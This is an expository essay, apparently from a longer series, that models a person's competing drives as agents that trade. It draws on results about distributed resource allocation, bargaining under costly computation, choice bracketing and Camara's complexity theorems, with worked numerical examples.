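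Endriss and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes the drives can find any deal that exists. With five drives and 60 separate hours, there are about 8.7 × 10^41 possible deals at every step, and only 240 of them move a single hour. But drives that run out of time can keep what they have gained so far.

Deals that move one hour at a time are enough to reach the best division when preferences are additive, meaning that each drive values a set of hours at the sum of its values for the individual hours. If the division isn't the best one, some hour is worth more to a drive that doesn't hold it, and that drive can buy it. Each hour moves only to drives that value it more, so it changes hands at most four times among five drives. If the hours can be split into blocks of at most *k* hours, and hours affect each other's value only within a block, deals of up to *k* hours are enough. One-hour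 deals aren't guaranteed to succeed for any class of preferences much broader than the additive ones.

Without payments, a deal must leave no drive worse off. If deals can be of any size, a sequence of them still ends with no Pareto improvement left, but it may not reach the highest total value. One-item deals are of little use, even if a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values, because a drive that gives away an item it values ends up worse off. They do reach the highest total if every drive also values each item at either 0 or 1, since a drive loses nothing by handing over an item it values at 0.

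### How long the sequence can be

If deals can be of any size, the drives can always reach the best division in a single deal, but the longest route can pass through every possible division. Suppose rest holds 30 hours that are worthless to it, and curiosity values them at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If each deal raised the total value by only 1, the drives would need more than a billion deals to reach the best division. They would need 30 if rest gave curiosity one hour per deal.

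Dunne (2011) proves in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation* that restricting deal size can make even the shortest route extremely long. In a small example, a drive starts with none of four hours and ends with hours 1, 2 and 4. One package deal could do this, but if each deal moves only one hour, the preferences Dunne constructs allow only one route, which takes seven deals. The drive receives hour 1, then 3, then 2, gives up 1, receives 4, gives up 3, and receives 1 again. Each deal raises the total value by 1, and any transfer that leaves this route lowers it.

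For *m* items, where *m* is at least 7, a route of this kind can require at least (77/256) × 2^*m* − 2 deals. If the items are 30 hours, that is about 323 million deals. Dunne concedes that the preferences behind this figure are highly artificial. If an extra item can never make a drive worse off, the proven minimum for the worst case falls to 19,709 deals for 30 hours and about 646 million for 60. The same figures hold when drives can't pay one another.

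Limiting how many drives can take part in each deal can be just as damaging. In some cases with four drives and 60 hours, a single four-party deal reaches the target, but three-party deals take at least 1,023 steps and no sequence of rational pairwise deals reaches it.

The drives may also be unable to tell whether a route exists. Deciding whether rational one-item deals can reach a particular improvement is NP-hard, even for two drives that always welcome extra items. *Reachability Properties in Distributed Negotiation* shows that some questions of this kind are PSPACE-complete, which makes them as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long that takes.

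### When trading in pairs is enough

Pairwise deals might be much easier for drives to find than deals among many. But *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities* (Goldman and Starr, 1982) gives an example in which three traders could all gain by trading together, though no two of them could both gain by trading only with each other. In the version below, three drives hold hours on three different days.

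| Drive | Hours held | Value of a Friday hour | Value of a Saturday hour | Value of a Sunday hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | One Friday, one Saturday | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Curiosity | One Saturday, one Sunday | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Company | One Sunday, one Friday | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Rest would trade only its Saturday hour for company's Friday hour, and company doesn't want the Saturday hour. The other pairs have the same problem. But if rest gives its Saturday hour to curiosity, curiosity gives its Sunday hour to company, and company gives its Friday hour to rest, each drive's utility rises from 3 to 4.

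Lotteries between two drives don't help, because each pair already maximises a weighted sum of its utilities. In these sums, rest must count twice as much as curiosity, curiosity twice as much as company, and company twice as much as rest. Each pair therefore behaves like a coherent agent, but no single set of weights fits all three drives, because rest would have to count eight times as much as itself.

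With side payments, the drives can complete the circular exchange through three two-way deals. Curiosity can pay rest 1.5 for the Saturday hour, rest can pay company 1.5 for the Friday hour, and company can pay curiosity 1.5 for the Sunday hour. Each drive gains 0.5 from each of its two deals and ends up with as much currency as it had at the start.

According to Goldman and Starr, Feldman (1973) proved a general theorem of this kind in *Bilateral Trading, Processes, Pairwise Optimality, and Pareto Optimality*. If every trader holds some of a good that they all value, and no pair can gain by trading, then no larger group can either. The shared good "acts like money" because every pair can price all other goods in terms of it.

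Another economist, Trout Rader, proved that the same conclusion holds when one trader has some of every good. In the example, a fourth drive with an hour on each day, all equally valuable to it, could trade with each of the others in turn and finish with the same hours it started with. Goldman and Starr extend both theorems to larger groups. Trade in groups of three is enough if all but one trader hold the common good, and trade in groups of four is enough if all but two do.

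These theorems describe where trade stops. *The Complexity of Exchange* (Axtell, 2005) examines how long trade takes to get there, and argues that decentralised exchange is feasible where central calculation of market prices is not. The number of pairwise trades needed is proportional to the number of agents times the square of the number of goods. For five drives and 60 goods, that is 18,000 multiplied by some constant.

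Axtell's traders solve an easier problem than finding market prices, which is PPAD-hard, so the two results are consistent. Prices vary from one trade to the next, wealth shifts between traders along the way, and some groups might have done better by trading only among themselves. These needn't be problems for drives that accept any improvement.

All these favourable results depend on conditions that drives may not meet. Feldman's theorem and its extensions assume divisible goods and, roughly, diminishing returns, whereas the agents in Dunne's examples want whole packages. Ghosal and Porter point out that Axtell also assumes a high level of information within each bargaining group. If two drives want packages, finding a single deal between them can be NP-hard, so even a small number of deals may still require a lot of computation.

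The typical case may be better than the worst one. Maroulis and Reiter (2008), in *Stable processes of exchange*, simulated trade under several kinds of preferences and found that it reached a Pareto optimum with high probability. Damamme, Beynier and colleagues (2015), in *The Power of Swap Deals in Distributed Resource Allocation*, studied agents that hold one indivisible item each. They found that pairwise swaps can lose a lot of efficiency, but reach a Pareto optimum for a natural class of preferences.

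Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet note in *Trajectories of Goods in Distributed Allocation* that limits on who can trade with whom usually rule out any guarantee of reaching an optimum. Drives could face such limits if some of them are never active at the same time.

### What drives could use as money

A currency for drives has to be something every drive wants and can divide finely, and its value to each drive can't depend much on what else that drive has. A person's money is one candidate. The drive for rest could spend it on a taxi home, the drive to learn on books, and the drive for company on dinner with friends.

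Probability is another candidate, because the drives can divide it as finely as they like. In the earlier swap between drives A and B, a chance of getting one of B's blocks balanced the trade where a whole block would have been too much.

All the drives have to want the prize. Suppose a draw will decide which of the three drives chooses how to spend a free day, and each values that choice at 6. If each starts with a one-third chance of winning, it can transfer an expected value of 1.5 to another drive by giving up 0.25 of its probability. The drives in the circle could then complete their three pairwise deals and each finish with a one-third chance.

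Drives might also offer promises in trade, such as letting curiosity decide what to do next weekend. In the thought experiment, drives always keep such promises. But a drive that judges each deal only by its immediate effect would place no value on a promise it could use later, so trading in promises requires drives that look ahead.

Any of these currencies can run out. Endriss and colleagues' theorem about the highest total assumes that every agent has unlimited money, and an agent may need almost as much as it stands to gain from the whole sequence. A drive that has already traded away its chance of choosing the free day can't offer it in a later trade. The currency's value may also change during trading, since a free day is worth less to the drive for rest once that drive has the whole weekend.

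### Finding even a local optimum

Drives might settle for a plan that no small change improves instead of searching for the best one. Such a plan always exists and is easy to recognise. If a plan has 60 yes-or-no features, each drive only has to report how much it values that plan and the 60 plans that differ from it in one feature.

Finding such a plan is much harder. In *The Communication Complexity of Local Search*, Babichenko, Dobzinski and Nisan (2018) consider two parties who each know only their own value for every plan. They prove that finding a plan whose combined value can't be raised by changing any single feature can require the parties to exchange a number of bits proportional to the square root of the number of plans, even if they choose their messages at random. Ignoring the constant, that is about a billion bits for 60 features. A link carrying a billion bits a second would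 take about a second to send them, but more than two years to send the bits needed for 112 features.

A simple method comes close to this limit. The drives score a random sample of plans, about as many as the square root of the total, then start from the best one and accept improvements one at a time. Few plans are likely to be better than the starting point, so the improvements shouldn't take much longer than the sampling.

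Babichenko and colleagues obtain a similar result for two drives that divide separate hours between them. Even if both have diminishing returns, finding a division whose total value can't be increased by transferring one hour takes communication that grows exponentially with the number of hours. Because the result concerns total value, it applies to drives that can compensate each other or have already fixed their weights.

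Drives that can read each other's preferences don't need to communicate them, but they still have to do the computation. For some preferences with diminishing returns and short descriptions, finding such a division is PLS-hard. PLS is the class of problems that involve finding a local optimum when each step of the search is easy to compute, and nobody knows a fast general method for the hardest of them.

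### How a stuck agent behaves

An agent at a local optimum rejects every small change, just as an agent with an efficient plan would. Nobody can drain its resources through a cycle of trades, because every deal it accepts raises the total value to its drives or, without payments, makes some drive better off and none worse off. Unlike an agent with an efficient plan, though, it will accept a package of changes after refusing each of them separately.

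The agent's plans also depend on the order in which its drives find their trades. Suppose rest holds the Friday and Saturday evenings from the first example and values each at 1. Curiosity and company value them as before, and the drives can trade only one evening at a time.

| Who buys first | After the first sale | After the second sale | Later one-evening deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity buys Friday, then Saturday | 3 | 7 | None, although a total of 8 is possible |
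| Company buys Friday, then Saturday | 4 | 8 | None, because 8 is the highest total |

Two people with identical drives could therefore settle into different routines, depending on which drive's trade for Friday happened to be considered first. If someone suggested a trade in which the drive for company got both evenings from curiosity, the first person would be willing to change at once.

Order can matter even when there is no limit on the size of deals. In the original choice of evening plans, the drives could switch from the sofa to either the documentary or the coin toss between an early night and the lecture. If they settle on the documentary first, rest will refuse to switch to the coin toss, which would lower its utility from 5 to 4.5. Curiosity will refuse the documentary if they have already agreed to the coin toss, because its utility would fall from 6 to 5. Both plans are efficient,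 so neither is merely a local optimum, but two people with these same drives could settle on different plans and each refuse the other's. The committees in Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* show the same dependence on history.

An observer would have to offer a package of trades that the drives would accept to tell an agent at a local optimum from one whose plan is efficient. When the only acceptable package involves many drives and many hours, finding it requires the same search that the drives failed to complete.

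## Bargaining when thinking is costly

Hardness results show how much work a search for trades can take, but not how much searching the drives should do or which drives should do it. Economists and computer scientists have studied both questions for companies and software agents that must use their own resources to think, and some of the answers also apply to drives.

### Paying for computation

Two delivery companies can save mileage by pooling their trucks and parcels, because one company's trucks may already pass the other's customers. But finding the shortest routes is NP-complete for each company alone, and the pooled problem is larger. Sandholm and Lesser (1997), in *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents*, put a price on computing in problems like this and asked which groups should form given that price.

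The analysis uses performance profiles, which record how good a solution an algorithm has found after each amount of computing. Longer runs find better solutions, but the gains usually shrink, so at some point another step costs more than it adds. A group's value is the quality of its solution at the best stopping point, minus the cost of the computing used to reach it.

Suppose the drives for rest and company can plan their weekends separately or together. The invented figures below are weighted utilities, so we can add them.

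| Planning steps | Quality for each drive planning alone | Quality for the pair planning together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 19 |
| 4 | 13 | 24 |
| 8 | 13 | 30 |

With no deduction for steps, the drives get 26 separately and 30 together. If each step subtracts 1 from the payoff, a drive planning alone should stop after two steps, for a net payoff of 12 − 2 = 10, while the pair should take all eight steps, for a net payoff of 30 − 8 = 22.

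| Price of a step | Best total apart | Best total together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 30 |
| 1 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | 14 | 13 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 |

At a price of 3 per step, the pair does worse than the separate drives. Joint planning could still produce a better weekend with more steps, but the pair does best by stopping after two, which yield 19 and cost 6. At a price of 8, the pair does better again, because nobody should take more than one step, and the pair takes one in total while the separate drives take two. A higher price therefore doesn't always favour smaller groups.

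Sandholm and Lesser conclude that the best way to divide agents into groups and the stability of those groups both depend significantly on the algorithms' performance profiles and the price of computing. Their experiments used real delivery data from five dispatch centres, each with a routing problem too large to solve exactly with the technology of the time.

The weekend example doesn't consider that rest and company could sign a contract to act together but still plan separately, which would give them 14 at a computational cost of 3. A high computational cost is therefore a reason for drives to plan separately, but not necessarily to avoid a common contract.

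### What to think about before a deadline

Parties with limited time also have to choose which problem to think about. In *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000), two parties have the same number of computing steps before a deadline. Each can spend a step on its own problem, the other party's problem or the joint one, and neither can see what the other is working on. At the deadline, one party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of what the other will receive if they carry out the proposer's joint solution. If the other refuses, each carries out its solution to its own problem.

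*Bargaining with limited computation* (Larson and Sandholm, 2001) studies deliberation equilibria, which are Nash equilibria in which each party's strategy covers what it computes as well as how it bargains. Standard game theory assumes that parties can compute without limit, so a strategy consists only of the offers a party makes and accepts. When computation is limited, a party may do better by departing from a strategy that was optimal without the limit.

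The party that receives the offer does best by spending every computing step on its own problem, whatever the proposer does. This raises the least it will accept, and the proposer has no reason to offer more than that. If both parties know in advance how good a solution each amount of computing will produce, the proposer also spends all its steps on one problem. It works on the joint problem if the joint solution will be worth more than the two separate ones combined, and on its own problem otherwise.

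This can waste a lot of computing. Suppose each drive has ten computing steps, enough to find a plan of its own worth 20. Ten steps on the joint problem would produce a plan worth 38, and twenty would produce one worth 46. After giving the receiver 20, the proposer would have only 18 left, so it works on its own plan instead, and the drives end up with 40 in total. They could have had 46 by sharing the work on the joint plan. If ten steps had been enough for a joint plan worth 42, the drives would have made the deal, but the receiver would have spent all its steps on a plan that nobody carried out.

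The proposer may spend computing steps on the receiver's problem when it doesn't know how good a separate plan the receiver has found. Suppose the proposer has a joint plan worth 42 and a separate plan worth 5, and the receiver's separate plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or 30. An offer of 30 always succeeds and leaves the proposer with 12. An offer of 10 succeeds half the time and leaves the proposer with 18.5 on average, so the proposer offers 10. If the receiver's plan is worth 30, the receiver refuses and both carry out their separate plans, for a total of 35 instead of 42.

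The proposer could find out which offer is needed by first running the same algorithm on the receiver's problem. Its average payoff would then be 22, and it would lose no deals. This is worthwhile if using those steps elsewhere would add less than 3.5 to its average payoff.

Further rounds of offers don't remove the problem. In Larson and Sandholm's *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents*, the parties can take turns making offers while they compute. Except in some special cases where more computing stops helping, they wait until the first deadline to make an offer, because an earlier one would reveal something about what they have computed, and even then they may fail to agree.

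Honest drives would avoid most of these losses. Each drive could report how good its separate plan was, so no other drive would have to work it out. Drives that share a body also have a common status quo and can't carry out separate plans for the same evening, which removes the main reason to work on separate plans. A program that runs all its drives could assign all twenty steps to the joint problem. The losses in these games come from parties who compute to get a larger share, a motive the thought experiment excludes. Real drives may haggle, though, which would make their search less efficient.

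### Leaving decisions for later

Parties can save effort by signing a contract that leaves some decisions open. *Satisficing Contracts* (Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, 2009) studies this in a two-party joint venture. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for accepting something good enough. The parties are fully rational except that they need time to work out what a choice would lead to. They also value later payoffs less than earlier ones.

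In a version for drives, rest and curiosity are considering a trip to the mountains. Preparation has a payoff of −2 for each drive. A day after committing to the trip, they learn the weather. If it is sunny, each drive gets 6. If it rains, they can stay in the hotel, which is worth 4 to each, or visit a cave, which is worth either 10 to each or 0 to each. Sun and rain are equally likely, and so are the cave's two possible values. Each day of thought gives the drives a 50% chance of working out the cave's value, and each day of delay reduces the value of a payoff by 10%.

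| Contract | Average value to each drive |
|---|---|
| Go now, and visit the cave if it rains | 2.95 |
| Work out the cave's value first, then go with a complete plan | 3.50 |
| Go now, and think about the cave only if it rains | 3.56 |

Because the thinking may take several days, it reduces the average value of whatever it delays to 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.9), or about 91 per cent. Once the drives know the cave's value, they will get either 10 from the cave or 4 from the hotel, for an average of 7. A complete plan delays the entire trip, so it is worth

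0.91 × (−2 + 0.45 × 6 + 0.45 × 7) = 3.50.

An open contract delays only the payoff in the rain:

−2 + 0.45 × 6 + 0.45 × 0.91 × 7 = 3.56.

The open contract is better whenever the chance of sun alone is worth more than the disutility of preparing. Here, that chance is worth 2.7. If the disutility were 3, thinking first would be slightly better, at 2.59 against 2.56 for the open contract.

The drives could write a clause about rain, but they leave it out because they may never need it. The contract should then name the drive that will decide what to do if it rains. The choice of drive matters only when one is more cautious and wants to think longer than the other. Suppose curiosity wants to leave at once and would visit the cave without further thought, while rest would hold up the trip to think first. If rest has the right to decide about the cave, it may agree to leave now, because curiosity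 can't rush it later. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud prove that an impatient party may offer this right to a cautious one even when the impatient party makes all the offers.

Parties write more complete contracts when they would disagree even after thinking. Each worries how the other would use the right to decide, and has a reason to hide what it learns. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud find that such parties tend to settle too much in advance, either by planning for more contingencies or by fixing a crude rule, such as always staying in the hotel. Honest drives would share what they learned, but a drive with the right to decide could still choose the option it prefers.

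A contract about which drive decides can still improve on a poor status quo. In the original evening example, suppose the drive for rest chooses an early night on four evenings a week and the drive for company chooses the party on the other three.

| Arrangement | Rest | Curiosity | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa every evening | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Rest decides four evenings, company three | 4.57 | 3.57 | 3.86 |
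| Documentary every evening | 5 | 5 | 6 |

All three drives prefer this arrangement to the sofa, and they can reach it without computing weights or looking for a compromise. Rest and company each have to find only their own favourite option, although even that can be NP-hard when many features interact.

The week isn't efficient, because the documentary would suit every drive better. The agent isn't coherent either, because under any fixed weights the documentary would score higher than the mixture of early nights and parties, and therefore higher than at least one of the two.

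### A preference for simple strategies

*Coase theorem, complexity and transaction costs* (Lee and Sabourian, 2007) instead models limited rationality as a preference for simple strategies over complicated ones. In the main game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus that arrives every period. If they don't reach an agreement in a period, they play a separate game that determines their payoffs.

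Some bargaining models represent a strategy as a machine that moves between internal states as the bargaining proceeds, and measure its complexity by the number of states. "Always ask for half" needs fewer states than "ask for half until the other player has refused twice, then ask for everything". In the version that gives complexity the least weight, a player chooses the simpler of two strategies only if both earn the same payoff.

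Without this preference, the game has many equilibria, some of which involve long delays or permanent disagreement. With it, only efficient equilibria remain, at least when the players are patient. But if the players must pay even a tiny fee to take part in each round of bargaining, every equilibrium is permanent disagreement, as Lee and Sabourian (2005) also report in *Efficiency in Negotiation*.

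The reason is easiest to see in the ordinary version of the game, where the players divide a single surplus and get nothing until they agree. Suppose their strategies ignore the past. The player making an offer will then offer only what the other could get by waiting a period and making its own offer. The other player therefore gains nothing by attending now, and saves the fee by staying away. To make attendance worthwhile, the players would have to respond differently after an absence. Strategies that do this need extra states, so the preference for simplicity eliminates them.

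The number of states measures how many different ways a strategy can respond to the past, not how much calculation each response takes. A drive that always proposed the joint plan with the highest weighted sum would need very few states, but it might have to solve an NP-hard problem to make its first proposal. A fixed timetable of a thousand different moves would need about a thousand states and almost no calculation. The players also know from the start how large the surplus is and how they can divide it, so they have nothing to search for. The efficiency and disagreement results are therefore not evidence about whether drives will find good plans.

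The participation fee more closely resembles the computation spent searching for trades. If a drive had to think before every round of bargaining and expected the other side to take all the gains, it might not bargain at all. The receiver in Larson and Sandholm's game neglects the joint problem for a similar reason. Here too, the loss comes from haggling over shares of the gains.

### Deciding how long to search

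When searching uses resources, drives need a rule for when to stop. In *The search for coalition formation in costly environments*, agents spend resources to find each possible partner, then decide whether to accept that partner or keep looking. Drives can search for plans in the same way.

Suppose the total gain from each new plan is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and considering a plan costs 2. If the best plan so far has a gain of *r*, considering one more raises the best gain by (100 − *r*)²/200 on average. This equals the cost of 2 when *r* is 80, so the drives should accept the first plan with a gain of at least 80. On average, they will consider five plans, at a total cost of 10, and accept one with a gain of 90.

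The rule is simple because it assumes the drives know how the gains are distributed. If they are wrong and no plan has a gain above 70, a drive that followed the rule would search forever. To avoid this, the drives have to learn the distribution as they search, and the best stopping rule then depends on everything they have seen.

Deciding how to control a search can quickly take more computing than the search itself. The procedure in Larson and Sandholm's *Deliberation in Equilibrium* for cases where the results of computing are uncertain works backwards from every state of knowledge the proposer could be in at the deadline. If each step on any of the three problems has two possible results, there are 672 final states after five steps. After 30 steps there are about 530 billion, which would take six days to examine at a million a second, and after 60 steps there are so many that it would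 take about 69 million years. If the proposer knew in advance what its computing would achieve and when the deadline would come, it would only have to compare two numbers.

A party can do this calculation once and use the results for many similar problems. But it also has to learn the performance profiles from earlier runs of its algorithms. According to Larson and Sandholm, the number of possible runs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With ten levels of quality and ten steps, their formula gives ten billion possible runs. Their paper on alternating offers acknowledges that even updating beliefs during a negotiation may take too much computation for an agent with limited computing power. The parties in *Satisficing Contracts* avoid this difficulty only because the model penalizes them for working out their payoffs but not for working out how long to think.

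If choosing a stopping rule also takes effort, the agent has to decide how much effort to spend on choosing it. That decision is another calculation that needs its own stopping rule, and so on without end. The agent can escape this regress only by using a rule it hasn't shown to be the best, which might come from habit, evolution or a designer. For example, the rule "consider plans until nine o'clock, then carry out the best one" takes almost no calculation, but it will sometimes stop the search just before the agent finds an excellent plan.

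The drives may also disagree about when to stop searching. A drive for rest that finds planning tiring would stop early, while a drive for company might keep looking for hours if the status quo is an evening alone. They may therefore need to agree on how long to search before they start looking for a contract, and they have to reach that agreement without another long search.

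## How much coherence a bounded agent can afford

An agent that can't search for long may still behave coherently. Missing mutually beneficial trades and being incoherent are separate failures, and some of the ways to be coherent that require the least computation miss such trades.

Suppose the person with free evenings does less planning by letting the drive for rest choose every Friday and the drive for company choose every Saturday. Each picks its favourite plan, so the person has an early night on Friday and goes to a party on Saturday.

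| Two evenings | Rest | Curiosity | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early night, then party | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Documentary both times | 10 | 10 | 12 |

All three drives would prefer two documentaries, so the arrangement is wasteful. Yet everything the person does fits a single utility function, which adds rest's utility from Friday's plan to company's utility from Saturday's. The earlier week, in which rest decided four evenings and company three, also fits a function of this kind. That week counts as incoherent only if the function must treat all evenings alike. By Harsanyi's theorem, a coherent agent that always respects unanimity must maximise a weighted sum of its drives' utilities. The Friday and Saturday function is not such a sum, so an agent that maximises it must sometimes override a preference that all its drives share.

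If the drive for rest determines the choice every evening, the agent is coherent and wastes nothing, but the drive for company scores 0. It would have scored 1 with the sofa and 6 with the documentary.

| | No waste | Waste |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | The drives maximise a weighted sum, or one drive decides everything | Each drive controls its own evenings |
| Incoherent | Drives with vetoes start from an efficient plan | Drives with vetoes are stuck at an inefficient plan |

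### Deciding each part separately

In economics, choice bracketing means splitting a large decision into parts and deciding each part without regard to the others. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) argues that a coherent agent with limited computing power has to bracket its choices.

In Camara's model, a decision-maker picks from a menu of lotteries. Each outcome is a list of numbers, such as the quantities of different goods or the incomes from different assets. On a product menu, the decision-maker picks one option for each part of the outcome, in any combination. A menu with thirty parts and two options for each takes only 60 entries to describe but allows about 1.07 billion combinations. A choice rule must specify a choice from every product menu and every menu of two lotteries.

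A choice rule is rational if it always maximises the expected value of some continuous utility function, which needn't be what the decision-maker cares about. It is tractable if a computer can carry it out in a time that grows polynomially with the length of the menu's description. This is a weak requirement, since a running time that grows as the hundredth power of the length still qualifies. Tractability limits the rule as a whole but never rules out a good choice from any particular menu, because a program could memorise the best choice from that menu.

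Camara first considers symmetric preferences, where the parts are interchangeable. If P and NP differ, a rule that is rational, tractable and symmetric must maximise a sum of separate functions, one for each part. The decision-maker can then choose the best option in each part without considering the other parts, which is called narrow bracketing. The person who gives Fridays to rest and Saturdays to company is bracketing narrowly.

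This is a severe restriction. An investor who cares only about total income has symmetric preferences. Their utility splits into a sum only if an extra pound is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor, which makes them indifferent to risk. A cautious investor who maximised expected utility on every product menu would be solving an NP-hard problem.

One of Camara's examples shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a person can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. They are offered an apple and a pear, and for each they must choose whether to receive it if a single coin toss lands heads or if it lands tails. Choosing heads for one and tails for the other guarantees a piece of fruit, while choosing heads for both gives only a 50 per cent chance. A narrow bracketer, who considers each choice separately, may well choose heads twice, because heads and tails are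 equally good for either fruit on its own.

With many fruits and many possible events, the best hedge is hard to find. Suppose all events are equally likely and each stands for a condition such as "p is true or q is false". Each fruit stands for one of the letters, and the person chooses between two lotteries for it, one standing for "true" and the other for "false". A lottery delivers its fruit in every event whose condition is met by giving the letter that value. The person therefore eats only in events whose conditions their choices meet, so maximising expected utility means meeting as many conditions as possible. This is NP-hard even when each condition contains only two letters. Camara shows how to build a similar menu for every symmetric utility function that isn't a sum.

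These hard menus all involve risk. If every option delivers a guaranteed amount and more is always better, the decision-maker can take the largest amount in each part. As with package requests, how hard it is to choose depends on both the preferences and the menu.

### Links between decisions

Most decisions aren't interchangeable. Camara gives the example of a person choosing where to live and whether to buy things like petrol and snow boots. The value of each purchase depends on the city but not on the other purchases, so the person can work out the best purchases for each city, then compare the cities. Camara calls such methods dynamic choice bracketing, because the group of decisions under consideration changes as the person works through them.

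A graph with one point for each decision defines which utility functions allow this. A line links two points unless the utility function is the sum of two terms, one that ignores the first decision and one that ignores the second. Deleting points and merging linked neighbours can reduce the graph to a set of points that are all linked to one another. The size of the largest set that can be reached this way is the Hadwiger number. A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

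In the example of choosing a city, every purchase is linked only to the city, so the Hadwiger number is 2 however many purchases there are, and the function is Hadwiger separable. For the cautious investor, the value of income from any asset depends on the income from all the others. With 1,000 assets, all 1,000 points are linked to one another, so the Hadwiger number is 1,000. The investor's function is not Hadwiger separable, because that number is far larger than the base-2 logarithm of 1,000, which is about 10.

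Camara's general theorem is that any rational and tractable rule must maximise a Hadwiger separable function. It assumes a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in which the program may also use a modest amount of advice, prepared in advance for each input length. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this version too, because its algorithm needs no advice.

The theorem is therefore no longer supported, although, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. Camara also proves a weaker version, assuming only that no polynomial-time method solves NP-complete problems, even with advice. In this version, a function is intractable if its Hadwiger number grows as fast as some fixed power of the number of decisions, such as the square root. That still rules out the cautious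 investor, but it doesn't settle the cases where the Hadwiger number grows faster than a logarithm but slower than any fixed power.

The refutation makes no difference to agents of any realistic size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's published algorithm still does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

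Camara also states a converse, that a dynamic bracketing method can quickly maximise any Hadwiger separable function. This appears to be too strong. The earlier grid of hours and days, which came from combining a drive for rest with a drive for curiosity, is a counterexample. Its function is Hadwiger separable, because no amount of merging can turn a flat grid into five points that are all linked to one another, but finding the best plan on a large grid is NP-hard. This only strengthens the case for bracketing, because it adds to the functions that a bounded agent can't maximise.

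The theorems concern perfect coherence. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara describes a program that finds the best option within a minute in 99 per cent of cases and picks something worse in the rest. Camara accepts that this may be perfectly reasonable, but the program isn't rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. An agent may therefore have enough computing power to be nearly coherent but not fully coherent.

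### Bracketing in the laboratory

People do bracket their choices, sometimes at a clear loss. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two choices at the same time:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000;
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000.

Seventy-three per cent of participants chose the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the two combinations directly, everyone chose the better one. In a later experiment with real money, Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker found that 28 per cent chose the worse pair and 11 per cent the better one.

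These experiments show that many people don't bracket broadly, meaning that they don't consider all the parts of a decision together. But the experiments can't show that people bracket narrowly, since someone might do something in between or follow no consistent rule. *Revealing choice bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) reports three experiments that could distinguish these possibilities. Participants chose investments, divided money between people, or shopped for fictitious goods whose value the experimenters had fixed. Each decision had separate parts, but the payment depended only on the total.

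In a simplified version of the shopping task, suppose a participant has 12 tokens to spend in each of two shops and earns the total number of apples multiplied by the total number of oranges. Apples cost 1 token in the first shop and 2 in the second, while oranges cost 2 in the first and 1 in the second. A narrow bracketer treats each shop as the whole problem, so they buy six apples and three oranges in the first, then three apples and six oranges in the second. They end up with nine of each and earn 81. A broad bracketer buys only apples in the first shop and only oranges in the second, and earns 12 × 12 = 144.

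In the other two experiments, Ellis and Freeman didn't know the participants' preferences in advance, so they repeated the same part in different decisions. A narrow bracketer should choose consistently in that part whatever the other parts contain. A broad bracketer may change what they choose there, but their totals should be consistent with one another.

Across the three experiments, 40 to 43 per cent of participants were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0 to 16 per cent with broad bracketing. Ellis and Freeman also adjusted for the range of behaviour each model can fit, since a model that can fit almost any behaviour will describe almost everyone. After this adjustment, narrow bracketing best described 74 per cent of participants, broad bracketing 13 per cent and an intermediate model 6 per cent.

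Computational complexity may not be why people bracket narrowly. Ellis and Freeman suggest that people may not know how to bracket broadly, may not realise how much they could gain by it, or may bracket narrowly to simplify the decision. They don't try to separate these explanations. Only the last is about the effort of thinking, and it still differs from Camara's explanation, which is about how fast the work grows as decisions multiply. The choices in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment have only four combinations, few enough to list easily. People might be applying a habit that serves them well in larger problems, but testing that would require an experiment that varies the number of linked decisions.

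### When an incoherent method does better

A bounded agent may have an objective that it can't maximise exactly. It could maximise an easier function and remain coherent, or it could use an approximate method for its real objective. Camara proves that for some objectives the approximate method is better, and that no utility function fits the resulting choices.

One such objective is the square root of a total. Suppose an agent faces 98 decisions, and exactly one of 100 equally likely events will happen. For each decision, the agent can choose a solo option, which yields 1 in a single event unique to that decision, or a shared option, which yields 1 in either of two events that are the same for every decision.

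| Method | Average value of the objective |
|---|---|
| Choose the shared option every time | 0.198 |
| Choose the solo option every time | 0.98 |
| Choose the shared option once and the solo option 97 times | 0.99 |

A narrow bracketer always chooses the shared option because it is twice as likely to produce a reward. It receives 98, whose square root is about 9.9, in two events out of 100 and nothing in the rest. The best plan, in the last row, is worth five times as much. With 9,998 decisions and 10,000 events, narrow bracketing achieves only about 2 per cent of the best value.

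A greedy method finds the best plan here. It takes the decisions in order and picks the option that adds most to the objective, given its earlier choices and assuming that later decisions yield nothing. It starts with a shared option, which adds 0.02, while a solo option would add 0.01. A second shared option would yield payoffs in the same two events as the first and add only about 0.008, so the method chooses solo options from then on. The greedy method guarantees at least half of the best possible value for any objective that never falls when a payoff rises and has diminishing returns.

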